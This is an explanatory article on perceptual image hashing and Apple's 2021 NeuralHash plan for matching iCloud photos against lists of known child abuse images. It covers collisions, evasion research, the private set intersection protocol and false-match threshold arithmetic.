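# Hash collisions against Apple's NeuralHash image-matching system in 2021

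## Perceptual hashes, collisions and evasion

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The comparison relied on NeuralHash, which uses a neural network to help turn each photo into a 96-bit string called a hash. Apple would treat matching hashes as a sign of matching pictures, so nobody would have to look at photos that did not match. Within two weeks, people outside Apple had extracted the network from Apple's software and produced unrelated pictures with the same hash. A dispute followed over whether such pairs could get an innocent person reported, and whether a guilty person could alter pictures so that they no longer matched. Apple later withdrew the plan.

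### The lists and why firms use them

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, circulates for years after the abuse. In the United States, reports of it go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit that has run a reporting line, the CyberTipline, since 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the line received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 from companies. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files sent to NCMEC over the past 20 years. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were unique.

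That repetition is why matching is useful. Once a trained analyst has judged an image, a computer can recognise further copies so that other people don't have to see it. NCMEC's staff review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had 3.2 million on its own list at the same date, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. Interpol and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection also keep databases, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Companies can lawfully keep hashes for comparison, but not the pictures themselves.

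A company that becomes aware of suspected CSAM on its service must report it to NCMEC under US law. Under the U.S. Code as it stood in January 2026, a large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to do so risks a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure. Federal law does not require companies to search for CSAM, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet*. Many search anyway, and using NCMEC's list is voluntary. Such a list can only be used to detect material that someone has already found, so detecting new abuse requires other methods.

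### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, and the same file always produces the same string. In a *cryptographic* hash function, the slightest change to the file changes the whole string. Hany Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021) demonstrates this with the older function MD5. The hash of the article's title begins 7b2cc72c, but changing the first letter from "A" to "a" produces a completely different string, beginning 6df033f2. Altering one pixel likewise changes an image's cryptographic hash, as the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains.

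This makes mistaken matches very rare, but it also means that the hash catches only exact copies. Shared pictures are rarely exact copies, because messaging apps shrink them, websites compress them, and people crop them or put text on top. Farid recounts that after a terrorist streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, and many more re-edited or re-filmed versions got past its matching software.

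A *perceptual* hash function has the opposite job. Its string should stay the same, or nearly the same, as long as a person would say that the picture is the same. Designers get there by throwing detail away and keeping something coarse, such as which parts of the picture are light and which are dark. One of the simplest versions, the average hash, shrinks a picture to a small grid of grey values and writes 1 for each value above the average and 0 for the others. The usual grid has 64 squares. Eight are enough to show how it works, with 0 for black and 255 for white:

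| Picture | Eight grey values | Average | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52, 61, 180, 200, 118, 140, 30, 147 | 116 | 00111101 |
| Same, every value 10 brighter | 62, 71, 190, 210, 128, 150, 40, 157 | 126 | 00111101 |
| Same as original, one value disturbed by compression | 52, 61, 180, 200, 115, 140, 30, 147 | 115.6 | 00110101 |
| Unrelated black-and-white pattern | 0, 0, 255, 255, 255, 255, 0, 255 | 159.4 | 00111101 |

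Brightening the picture raises the average by as much as it raises each value, so no bit changes, although a cryptographic hash of the same eight numbers would have changed beyond recognition. Compression moves the fifth value from just above the average to just below it, which flips one bit. The picture in the last row looks nothing like the original but has the same hash, because the function records only whether each value is above the average, and the two pictures match in that respect.

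The function compares pictures without identifying what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. NeuralHash replaces the grid of grey values with features that a neural network has learned to extract, but like the toy function, it ends with a row of yes-or-no decisions.

### Distance and the two kinds of error

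Harmless changes to an image occasionally flip a bit of its hash, so a matching system needs to measure how far apart two hashes are. The *Hamming distance* is the number of positions at which they differ. The original and the compressed copy above are at distance 1. Some researchers give the distance as a share of all bits, which is 12.5% here. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021), a study of attacks on NeuralHash, does this. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's 2009 perceptual hash, is a list of numbers, and researchers usually measure the straight-line distance between two such lists. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold and treats any pair of hashes within it as a match.

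The system can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a match between different pictures, and a *false negative* is a failure to match a picture with an altered copy of itself. Allowing a greater distance between matching hashes catches more altered copies but also lets in more false positives. In the toy example, a system that requires identical hashes misses the compressed copy. Accepting a distance of up to 1 catches the copy, but raises the number of matching hashes from one to nine of the 256 possible. For a 96-bit hash, accepting a distance of up to 2 raises the number from one to 4,657.

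Diane Leblanc-Albarel and Bart Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven, measured this trade-off in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. They ran PhotoDNA over 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, among which they had identified at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates that should match. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the duplicates and made one false match. Raising the threshold to 175 cut the misses to 17.8% but increased the false matches to 32. Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold it uses, so these figures cannot be taken as the live service's error rates.

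Even one false match per 200,000 photographs would produce thousands of false matches across billions of photographs. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would flag 100,000 innocent pictures for every billion uploaded, and Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, calls such a rate untenable on a large platform. Changing the match threshold reduces either false positives or missed matches while increasing the other. A better hash function can reduce both, but Ofcom knew of none that was free of error, so operators have human reviewers check the matches.

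### Collisions, forced matches and evasion

A *collision* is two different pictures with the same hash. It is *natural* if nobody altered either picture to cause it, and *forced* if somebody changed one picture on purpose so that its hash matches the other's. *Evasion* is altering a picture that is on the list so that its hash no longer matches. Arguments about NeuralHash have often confused these, though they differ greatly in difficulty and consequences.

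Finding any two pictures with the same hash takes far fewer pictures than matching a hash chosen in advance. The same is true of birthdays. In a room of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. You would need to meet 253 people for even odds of finding someone with your own birthday. Likewise, *n* pictures form about *n*²/2 pairs, and with an ideal 96-bit hash each pair collides with probability 1 in 2^96. A collision therefore becomes likely once *n* reaches about 2^48, or roughly 280 trillion pictures, which cryptographers call the birthday bound.

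Comparing pictures with each other doesn't help to match one given hash. Each new picture has a 1 in 2^96 chance of matching it, so someone trying pictures at random should expect to need about 2^96 of them, or 8 followed by 28 zeros. If a system accepts near-matches, the number falls, to about 2^84 when two wrong bits are allowed, but that is still far too many to try.

An honest user's photo matches a list by chance only when it collides with one of the listed hashes. Two holiday photos that collide with each other do no harm, since neither is on a list. Against a list of 12.1 million, the size of NCMEC's, an ideal 96-bit hash would produce one accidental match in about 6.5 × 10^21 photos. A demonstration that two innocent pictures collide is therefore evidence about the quality of the hash function, but not an example of anyone being falsely flagged.

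These calculations assume that each bit is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Perceptual hashes violate this assumption by design, because similar pictures must have similar hashes and people photograph the same sorts of things. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash came close to the ideal on photographs without people but fell well short on faces, where some bits are heavily biased and many are correlated. In practice, collisions can therefore occur long before the 2^48th picture.

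These calculations also assume that an attacker tries pictures at random. An attacker who can work out how to alter a picture to change its hash as desired needs far fewer than 2^96 attempts, so the length of the hash gives much less protection than that number suggests. It gives hardly any against evasion. Forcing a collision requires setting all 96 bits to prescribed values, or nearly all if the system tolerates some mismatches, while evading a match only requires flipping more bits than the threshold allows, and any bits will do. A more generous threshold makes evasion harder and forced collisions easier, which is the same trade-off between the two types of error, except that an opponent now chooses the pictures.

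### Gradients, and what an attacker has in hand

Neural networks make it easy to work out how to change a picture to get a different output. A network computes its output from the picture through a long chain of multiplications and additions with stored numbers, called *weights*. Calculus gives the rate at which the output would rise or fall as each number in the picture changes. Together, these rates form the *gradient*. An attacker can use the gradient to adjust the picture while keeping the weights fixed, much as developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training.

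Very small changes are enough because there are so many of them. A colour picture 360 pixels square contains 388,800 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single step of brightness moves the output by only 0.001. Random noise of one step per number would mostly cancel out and move the output by about 0.6. If every number instead moved one step in the direction given by the gradient, the effects would add up to almost 389. A viewer would have trouble seeing either change. Real networks respond less regularly than this, so attackers often take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. Struppek and colleagues link their attacks on NeuralHash to earlier research on *adversarial* changes, which began with programs that label images and showed that pixel changes people hardly notice can produce the wrong label.

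An attacker needs the weights to compute the gradient directly, and an attack by someone who has them is called a *white-box* attack. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit pictures and see their hashes, or perhaps only whether a picture matched. Black-box attackers can still make progress by comparing inputs with outputs, but they need many more queries, and a company that runs the hash on its own servers can watch for such probing and block it.

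Where the hashing takes place therefore affects security as well as privacy. For years firms matched pictures on their servers, which had to be able to see the pictures. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the sender and receiver hold the keys. *Client-side scanning* is the proposed workaround, in which the user's own device checks the content before encrypting or uploading it. Critics object that the same system would search for whatever its operator put on the list. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's concerns include its use to detect political dissent and identify whistleblowers.

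A phone needs the hash function to compute a hash, so every phone must store it, and a determined owner can extract it. Farid named this as the main drawback of on-device hashing. As a partial remedy, he proposed that the phone do only the first part of the calculation and the server finish it, so that no phone holds the whole function. Ofcom saw a trade-off between secrecy, which best protects a perceptual hash against attack, and open scrutiny, which could reduce its ordinary mistakes and make the public more willing to accept it.

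## Weaknesses of PhotoDNA and similar hashes known before August 2021

By August 2021 companies had been matching uploads against lists of known abuse images for almost twelve years, mostly with PhotoDNA. In 2018 it accounted for more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, according to *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Hany Farid's 2019 testimony to a US House committee. Researchers had broken several other perceptual hashes by forcing collisions and by evading matches. None of their studies covered PhotoDNA, whose algorithm Microsoft kept secret.

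### What Microsoft and Farid disclosed about PhotoDNA

In 2003 the US attorney general asked the large technology firms for a way to keep abuse images off their networks. By Farid's account, they did nothing for five years. They had been thinking about software that could judge whether a new picture showed a child, how old the child was and whether the act was sexual, which was beyond the computers of the time. In an interview with Neil Fairbrother for *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), Farid recalled a meeting at which Ernie Allen, then head of NCMEC, mentioned that the same pictures kept coming back year after year. Farid proposed the easier task of recognising copies of pictures that NCMEC's staff had already judged.

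Microsoft (2009) announced PhotoDNA in December of that year, crediting its research division with creating it and Farid with developing it further. In a Microsoft feature article, Farid described the original signature as so fragile that the tiniest change to a picture altered it completely. His work with the company made it tolerate small changes. Microsoft first used PhotoDNA on its Bing search engine and its SkyDrive storage service. Facebook followed in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016, according to Farid's overview of perceptual hashing.

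Microsoft has never published the PhotoDNA algorithm, but it has released a rough outline. The Forensic Photoshop blog post *Microsoft develops image DNA technology* (2009) relays a news report that PhotoDNA turns the picture grey, cuts it into blocks and converts the "intensity gradients" in the blocks into a signature. These gradients are the changes in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the gradients that an attacker computes from a neural network.

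Farid explains why hashes based on changes in brightness across a picture work better than hashes based on brightness or colour. Two landscapes with blue sky above and green hills below have much the same colours in the same places, so a hash of average colours would be nearly the same for both. Their edges differ more, and edges stay in place when somebody shifts a picture's colours. His teaching example divides a picture into six rows of six blocks and records the average change in brightness in each, which gives 36 numbers for a greyscale picture. This hash tolerates simple colour changes but not cropping or rotation. It is only an illustration, and Farid withholds the details of the real systems.

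PhotoDNA's output is longer, at 1,152 bits, enough for 144 numbers from 0 to 255. Microsoft licenses the program for free, but only to organisations it approves, and also keeps the match threshold secret.

### Where "one in 50 billion" came from

Outsiders also had no way to check how often PhotoDNA matched the wrong picture. They had to rely on figures from the people who built or promoted it, and these figures changed over the years:

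| Source | Stated rate of false matches |
|---|---|
| Farid at a briefing in December 2009, as reported by The Washington Times (2010) | less than 1 in 1 billion |
| A case study by ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children | 1 in 10 billion |
| Farid's testimony to the House committee, October 2019 | approximately 1 in 50 billion |

The last figure became the standard one. Farid called it an "expected error rate" and gave no method, data or threshold. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced later uses of the number back to this testimony, including one in a 2023 European Commission report that describes the rate as an estimate "based on testing". The two researchers know of no independent evaluation that has confirmed it.

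The error rate of one in 50 billion that Farid gave in 2019 as PhotoDNA's performance is the same as a target from 2008. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel recount that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid listed that year what any matching technology would have to achieve. It had to process a picture in under two milliseconds, wrongly label no more than one picture in 50 billion, correctly label at least 99% of abuse pictures, and reveal nothing identifiable about them. When Fairbrother read Farid the list in 2021 and called it "set up to fail", Farid agreed and said that any one of the requirements would have been impossible to meet, then or now, but he was talking about software that judges unseen pictures. A few minutes later he gave one in roughly 50 billion as PhotoDNA's actual distinctness.

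If a test of *n* pictures produces no false match, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in *n*. Showing a rate below one in 50 billion this way would take 150 billion pictures. Microsoft's *500 million friends against child exploitation*, a post of May 2011, put the number of images the company had checked so far at more than two billion. Even two billion checks without a false match would show only that the rate was below about one in 670 million. Measuring the distances between unrelated pictures and extrapolating to very small distances would take fewer pictures, but the result would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution of distances.

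It is also unclear whether the rate means one error per 50 billion pictures checked or one per 50 billion comparisons between a picture and an entry on a list. Farid compared it with the error rate of a program that labels pictures, which suggests the first reading. A service with a billion uploads a day would then have one false match every 50 days. Under the second reading, the same service would have about 240,000 false matches a day with a list of 12.1 million hashes, because it compares each upload with every entry. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's results on face photographs fit the second reading better, because at their stricter threshold PhotoDNA made one false match in roughly 20 billion pairs. That is a single false match on one kind of picture, but it suggests that the rate may be roughly right for pairs and badly wrong for uploads.

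### pHash and PDQ, the designs anyone could test

Researchers studied perceptual hashing using programs with public code. The best known is pHash, which Christoph Zauner introduced in a 2010 thesis. It shrinks a picture to a small grey square and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the square as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. pHash discards the fine patterns because compression and resizing change them most. It then records a 1 for each remaining pattern whose strength is above the median and a 0 for the others. A simpler program, dHash, records whether the picture gets brighter or darker from each pixel to its neighbour.

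In 2019 Facebook released PDQ, a 256-bit hash modelled on pHash, as open-source software, together with a version for video. PDQ hashes are compared by Hamming distance. The release let anyone, including people who wanted to evade the hash, run it on as many pictures as they liked and look for failures.

### Forced collisions in 2020

In November 2020 two Facebook researchers, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, tested how easily someone who knew a hashing algorithm could give one picture the hash of another. They attacked the average hash, dHash, pHash and six hashes built on neural networks (*Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, 2020). To make the neural hashes, they took networks trained to label photographs, reduced each network's output to a shorter list of numbers with a fixed projection, and turned each number into a bit.

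When the researchers looked up slightly altered pictures, the neural hashes gave the right answer between 77% and 88% of the time, compared with about 61% for the hand-made hashes. This is a reason a company might want a neural network for this job.

For each set-up, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of pictures of different kinds of things and 1,000 pairs of the same kind. They altered one picture in each pair, following the gradient, until its hash equalled the other's. The last step of a hash turns a number into 0 or 1, and a small change in the number usually doesn't change the result, so the researchers replaced that step with a smooth curve during the search. They counted only exact matches as successes, although a working system would usually accept near-matches.

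The attacks succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts against 256-bit hashes, including 97.3% against pHash and 100% against four of the six neural hashes. Almost none of these successes were due to chance, since unaltered pictures shared a hash at a rate of 0.002 for the average hash and 0.000 for all the others.

The researchers were mainly worried that someone could corrupt the list. An attacker could alter a forbidden picture so that its hash equals that of a popular harmless one, then wait for a reviewer to add it to the list. The reviewer would be right to add it, because the picture is forbidden, but the system would then flag every copy of the harmless one.

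Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer also looked at attackers who knew only part of a hash's design. Collisions made for one neural network often worked on a hash that used a similar network, even if the final steps differed. The three hand-made hashes all begin by shrinking the picture in much the same way, so an attacker who knew only that step could produce collisions in all three. But collisions made for a neural hash rarely worked on a hand-made one, or the reverse. The researchers advised companies to keep their algorithms secret, including general facts such as which network they started from, and to combine a neural hash with a hand-made one so that an attacker has to fool both at once. They did not test PDQ, but the warning about secrecy applied to it, because Facebook had published its code the year before.

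### Evasion studies in 2021

Evasion should be easier than forcing a collision. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye), first posted in June 2021, tested evasion against the average hash, dHash, two versions of pHash, and PDQ. In the main attack, the attacker could submit pictures and read their hashes but knew nothing about how the function worked. In more than 99.9% of cases, the attack produced a picture that no longer matched but still looked much like the original. This figure comes from a revised version of the paper that also discusses Apple's plan, so the June figure may have differed slightly.

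The operator could add the altered copies to its list, but this would not help much because the attack produced many different alterations of the same picture, and nobody could list them all in advance. The operator could also accept matches at a greater distance, but Jain and colleagues estimated that a threshold loose enough to make the attack harder would probably mean flagging and decrypting more than a billion images a day.

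The attack required the attacker to have a picture from the list, know the threshold, and be able to hash as many trial pictures as he wanted without the server noticing, and these conditions are not always met. The last one holds when hashing takes place on the user's own device, as in the arrangement studied, but not when it takes place on a company's servers.

Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, tested attacks under conditions closer to server-side matching. They presented the paper in November 2021, after Apple's announcement, though they must have done much of the work around the same time. They first tested pHash and a more robust variant on three sets of pictures, then turned to four reverse image search engines, which find copies of a picture that a user uploads. They had no access to the engines' software, but reported high success against TinEye and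 Bing and moderate success against Google and Yandex. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning, a group of security researchers took this as proof that evasion can work against a server that allows only a limited number of queries. They added that a change which confuses one perceptual hash is likely to confuse many others.

That seems to conflict with Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, who found that their attacks on neural hashes rarely worked on hand-designed ones. The results probably differ because the attacks had different goals. An image altered to produce exact hash bits under one function will produce different bits under another, but a change that moves an image's hash far enough under one function may well do so under the other.

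### How much protection secrecy gave PhotoDNA

Secrecy protected PhotoDNA well against forced collisions. To make an innocent picture match, someone would have needed the hash of a listed picture and a way to compute hashes for trial pictures, and the companies that used PhotoDNA kept both secret.

PhotoDNA's main protection against evasion was that the matching ran on company servers. Outsiders could have used pHash at home to prepare altered pictures and hoped that the changes would also evade PhotoDNA, but to find out they would have had to upload abuse images to a company that reports matches. Farid told Fairbrother that a single recognised picture among a thousand can lead to a warrant for the rest. Anyone can query a reverse image search engine as often as they like, so the results of Hao and colleagues probably overstate how easily someone could have probed PhotoDNA.

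Secrecy lasted only as long as every licensee kept its copy safe. Several leaks eventually let researchers run the program themselves.

Moving the hash onto phones would give up both kinds of protection. Farid suggested doing so in his 2019 testimony, as one way to keep matching images on services with end-to-end encryption. He told the committee that nobody could extract identifying information from the signature sent with each encrypted message, but did not discuss what would happen if somebody extracted the hash function from the device. He also suggested a form of encryption that lets a server hash a picture without decrypting it, which would have kept the function off the phone.

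Apple therefore had good reason to expect both forced collisions and evasion. NeuralHash has the same general design as the neural hashes that Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had broken nine months earlier: a network, a fixed projection and a final step that produces bits. Its 96-bit hash is also much shorter than the 256-bit versions they attacked, so an attacker has fewer bits to match. Once somebody had the weights, forced collisions were close to certain. Jain and colleagues had warned about evasion two months before Apple's announcement.

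The earlier studies could not show how quickly someone would extract NeuralHash's weights from an iPhone, or whether one false match would matter in a system that required about 30 before anyone could review the images. They also revealed little about the risk of natural collisions. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had found almost none, but they used ImageNet, a general collection of photographs of animals and objects. Abuse images show people, and later tests on faces gave much worse results.

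## What Apple announced in August 2021 and how NeuralHash worked

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced three software changes for users in the United States, due in system updates later that year. Apple described all three on one web page, but New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) explains that they worked separately and affected different people. In Messages, a program on a child's phone would warn about sexually explicit pictures and, if the child was under 13 and the parents had asked for it, notify the parents. Siri and Search would direct people to sources of help. The third change, to iCloud Photos, used NeuralHash. The iCloud system could only recognise copies of pictures on a list, while the Messages program was meant to classify pictures nobody had seen before. If the owner had switched iCloud Photos off, the iCloud system hashed nothing.

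Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) outlined the matching and put the error rate at less than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion per year. It gave neither the number of matches needed before Apple acted nor the hash's own error rate. Apple also released a 12-page technical document, but Caudill (2021) wrote on his blog on 10 August that it had too little detail for experts to understand the system with confidence.

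On 13 August, Apple published *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021), a paper on who might attack or abuse the system and how. It gave test results and an initial match threshold of 30 photos. The threshold had already come out in an interview with Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).

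### From a photograph to 96 bits

Neither of Apple's papers gives the size of the network. Its dimensions are known from a copy that outsiders took from Apple's software later that month. Struppek and colleagues, among others, then studied that copy.

NeuralHash first resizes the photo to a colour square of 360 by 360 pixels, or 388,800 numbers. These go into a modified version of MobileNetV3, a network that Google designed to run on phones. The modified version has about 1.8 million weights. It slides small grids of weights across the picture to pick out simple patterns such as edges, then does the same to the results to pick out combinations of patterns. Its output is a list of 128 numbers, called a *descriptor*.

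In the last step, NeuralHash multiplies the descriptor by a fixed matrix with 128 rows and 96 columns. Each column produces one bit of the hash. NeuralHash multiplies each number in the descriptor by the corresponding number in the column and adds up the products. If the total is negative, the bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The finished hash takes up 12 bytes, compared with 388,800 for the resized photo.

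A smaller case shows what a column does. Suppose the descriptor had only two numbers and the column held 1 and −2:

| Picture | Descriptor | Total | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Lightly compressed copy | 2.8, 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Heavily compressed copy | 2.6, 1.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Unrelated picture | 1.0, 4.0 | −7.0 | 0 |

If a descriptor had only two numbers, it would be a point on a sheet of paper. The column would define a straight line through the origin, and the bit would record which side of the line the point is on. With 128 numbers, the descriptor is a point in 128-dimensional space, and the dividing surface is a *hyperplane*. NeuralHash has 96 hyperplanes, and its hash records which side of each one the descriptor is on.

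Only the direction of the descriptor from the origin matters, because doubling all its numbers doesn't change any of the hash bits. A random hyperplane separates two descriptors with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two descriptors one degree apart would therefore agree on all 96 bits about 59% of the time. At ten degrees the chance falls to about 0.4%, and at a right angle it is 1 in 2^96. The network has to give a photo and its copies descriptors that point in almost exactly the same direction.

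### How Apple trained the network

Apple trained the network on pairs of pictures, a method known as contrastive training. Developers crop, recompress or otherwise alter a picture to make a copy that a person would still call the same picture. They adjust the network's weights to bring the descriptors of the picture and its copy closer together, and to push the picture's descriptor away from that of a different picture. Nobody has to label what the pictures show, because the developers already know which ones are copies.

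Apple stated in its threat-model paper that it had not trained NeuralHash on CSAM and that the network could not judge whether an unfamiliar picture was abusive. This contradicts the Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021), which describes the training pairs as starting from abuse images.

In its announcement paper, Apple gives an example of a colour photograph and a black-and-white version with the same hash, and says that slight cropping and resizing also leave the hash unchanged. Training a network to ignore such changes covers the alterations its developers anticipated and similar ones, but gives no assurance about changes designed using the network's weights.

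### The list of known images

Apple could not lawfully hold the pictures, so child safety organisations would run NeuralHash on their own collections and send Apple the hashes. Apple said it would keep only hashes submitted by at least two organisations in countries with different governments. This was meant to stop a single organisation, or a government pressuring it, from adding an unrelated picture. Every iPhone would receive the same encrypted list as part of the operating system, so that Apple could not send a special list to one person. Apple also promised to publish a short code for each version of the list, which users could compare with the code on their phones.

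### How a phone would match a photo without learning the result

Apple did not want users to read the list or to see for itself the hashes of photos that were not on it. It used *private set intersection*, a family of methods that let two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the version built for this system.

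The method uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. Computers can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the product to the number. Apple would pick a secret number α, turn each listed hash into a point on the curve, and multiply that point by α. The results would go into a table on every phone. Random points would fill the empty slots, and nobody without α could tell them from the entries for listed hashes.

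The photo's own hash would determine which two slots in the table to check. Say the photo's hash becomes the point H, and the slot holds the point P. G is a fixed public point, and L is α times G, which Apple would also publish. The phone picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

Q = βH + γG

S = βP + γL

The phone turns S into an encryption key, encrypts information about the photo with that key, and sends Apple the encrypted information and Q, but not S. Apple's server multiplies Q by α, which gives βαH + γαG, or βαH + γL. If the photo's hash is the one in that slot, P equals αH, so the server's result is exactly S and it can decrypt the information. If the slot holds anything else, the result is an unrelated point and the server can't decrypt it. The phone does the same work either way, and that work doesn't reveal whether there was a match.

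Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* describes at least three sets of hash functions in this system, a common source of confusion. NeuralHash converts an image into 96 bits. The others map those bits to table positions and points on an elliptic curve, without preserving similarity between inputs.

The table's design could cause missed matches because a few listed hashes might not fit. Bhowmick and colleagues accepted dropping these hashes because an updated table would leave out a different few.

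### Vouchers, shares and dummy matches

The phone would upload a package called a safety voucher with every photo. The voucher has two layers of encryption, and the matching step can open the outer one. The inner layer contains the photo's NeuralHash and a low-resolution copy of the photo. The phone encrypts this layer with a key that is the same for all of an account's photos, and Apple would not have that key.

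Each outer layer also contains a *share* of the account key, created with a method called threshold secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, but if only one point is known, the line could cross the vertical axis anywhere. The phone hides the key as the place where a curve crosses that axis, and each share is one point on the curve. More complicated curves take more points to determine. With too few shares, every possible key remains equally likely, so no amount of computing power could recover the right one.

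In Bhowmick and colleagues' design, a threshold of t requires t + 1 shares, so a threshold of 30 would mean 31 matching photos. Apple's announcement paper uses an example in which any ten shares meet a threshold of ten. Elsewhere, Apple wrote of accounts that "exceed" the threshold, which fits the protocol, but most descriptions of the system, including the calculations below, use 30 matching photos.

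Apple also wanted to avoid knowing how many matches an account had while the number was below the threshold. The phone would therefore sometimes replace a photo's real voucher with a *synthetic voucher* containing noise. The server could open the outer layer of a synthetic voucher, as it could for a real match, but the share inside would be fake and would not count toward the threshold. Below the threshold, the server could not tell real matches from synthetic ones. Once an account had enough real matches, a mathematical check would separate the real shares from the fake ones, and the server could rebuild the key and open the vouchers of matching photos but no others. A listed photo would occasionally go uncounted because a synthetic voucher had replaced its real one.

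### Whether the system accepted near-matches

Later papers disagree about whether Apple's system would match two hashes that differed slightly. This is partly because Apple called its protocol "fuzzy", a word cryptographers often use for methods that find entries within a set distance of each other.

In the protocol paper, Bhowmick and colleagues counted a photo as a match only if its hash was in the server's set, so all 96 bits had to be equal. The algebra above requires an exact match, because two hashes that differ in one bit become unrelated points on the curve. The paper uses "fuzzy" for the synthetic vouchers, which obscure the number of matches. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) also assumes exact matching and treats equal hashes for similar images as something NeuralHash is supposed to produce.

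Exact matching requires the network to produce the same 96 bits after an image is compressed. If compression flipped each bit with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, only 38% of compressed copies would match. At 0.1% per bit, 91% would. Exact matching also means that changing a single bit would be enough to evade detection.

### Apple's tests and the threshold of 30

To test the hash, Apple compared 100 million photographs that were not abuse images with hashes made from NCMEC's collection. Three matched, and human reviewers confirmed that all three were errors. In a separate test of about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, none matched. Apple did not describe where the photographs came from or how many hashes the list contained.

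Three errors in 100 million is a low rate, but an ideal 96-bit hash would almost certainly have made none. Apple's test therefore showed that the hashes of unrelated pictures collided much more often than random bits would.

The smaller test used pictures more like those on the list, since both kinds show naked people. It found no errors in 500,000 pictures, but by the rule used earlier for PhotoDNA, the true error rate could still be as high as about six in a million. That is about 200 times the rate of three in 100 million measured on ordinary photographs.

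To allow for a higher rate in practice, Apple assumed a worst case of one false match per million photos. It described this as a margin of two orders of magnitude, although one in a million is 33 times the measured rate. It then chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion, assuming that every library was larger than the largest one on iCloud.

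The *Poisson distribution* gives a way to check this. It describes how many rare events to expect when each one happens independently of the others. If the average number of false matches in a library is λ, the chance of exactly *k* is e^-λ × λ^k / *k*!, and adding up the results for 30, 31, 32 and so on gives the chance of reaching the threshold. At Apple's worst-case rate:

| Photos in the library | Expected false matches | Chance of at least 30 |
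|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1.4 × 10^-33 |
| 6 million | 6 | 2.6 × 10^-12 |
| 10 million | 10 | 2.5 × 10^-7 |
| 20 million | 20 | 2.2% |

A threshold of 30 matches meets the one-in-a-trillion target for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos. Apple did not publish the library size it assumed. If the server needed 31 matches, as in the protocol paper, the probability of falsely flagging an account with 6 million photos would fall to 4.9 × 10^-13, which also meets the target.

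The threshold would still protect against false flags if the hash were considerably less accurate. If the true false-match rate were six in a million, a library of 1 million photos would have six expected false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 would be the same 2.6 × 10^-12. But the protection weakens quickly at higher rates. With 20 expected false matches, about one such library in 46 would reach the threshold.

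### When errors are not independent

The calculation assumes that each photo matches or fails to match independently of the others. People often take several nearly identical pictures in a row, and if one matched a listed hash by chance, the others might well match too. In a hypothetical library of 1 million photos made up of 100,000 bursts of ten, all ten photos in a burst share a hash, and each burst has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The average number of false matches is still one, but three falsely matching bursts are enough to reach 30. The chance of that is about 1 in 6,500, compared with 1.4 × 10^-33 for independent photos. This is an extreme case, because the photos in a real burst would seldom all have the same 96-bit hash.

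Bhowmick and colleagues recognised part of this problem. Their protocol counts a photo once even if several of a user's devices upload it, but it counts near-duplicates with different identifiers separately. They wrote that a mechanism outside the protocol handled these near-duplicates, but they did not describe it. Whether Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure holds depends partly on that mechanism.

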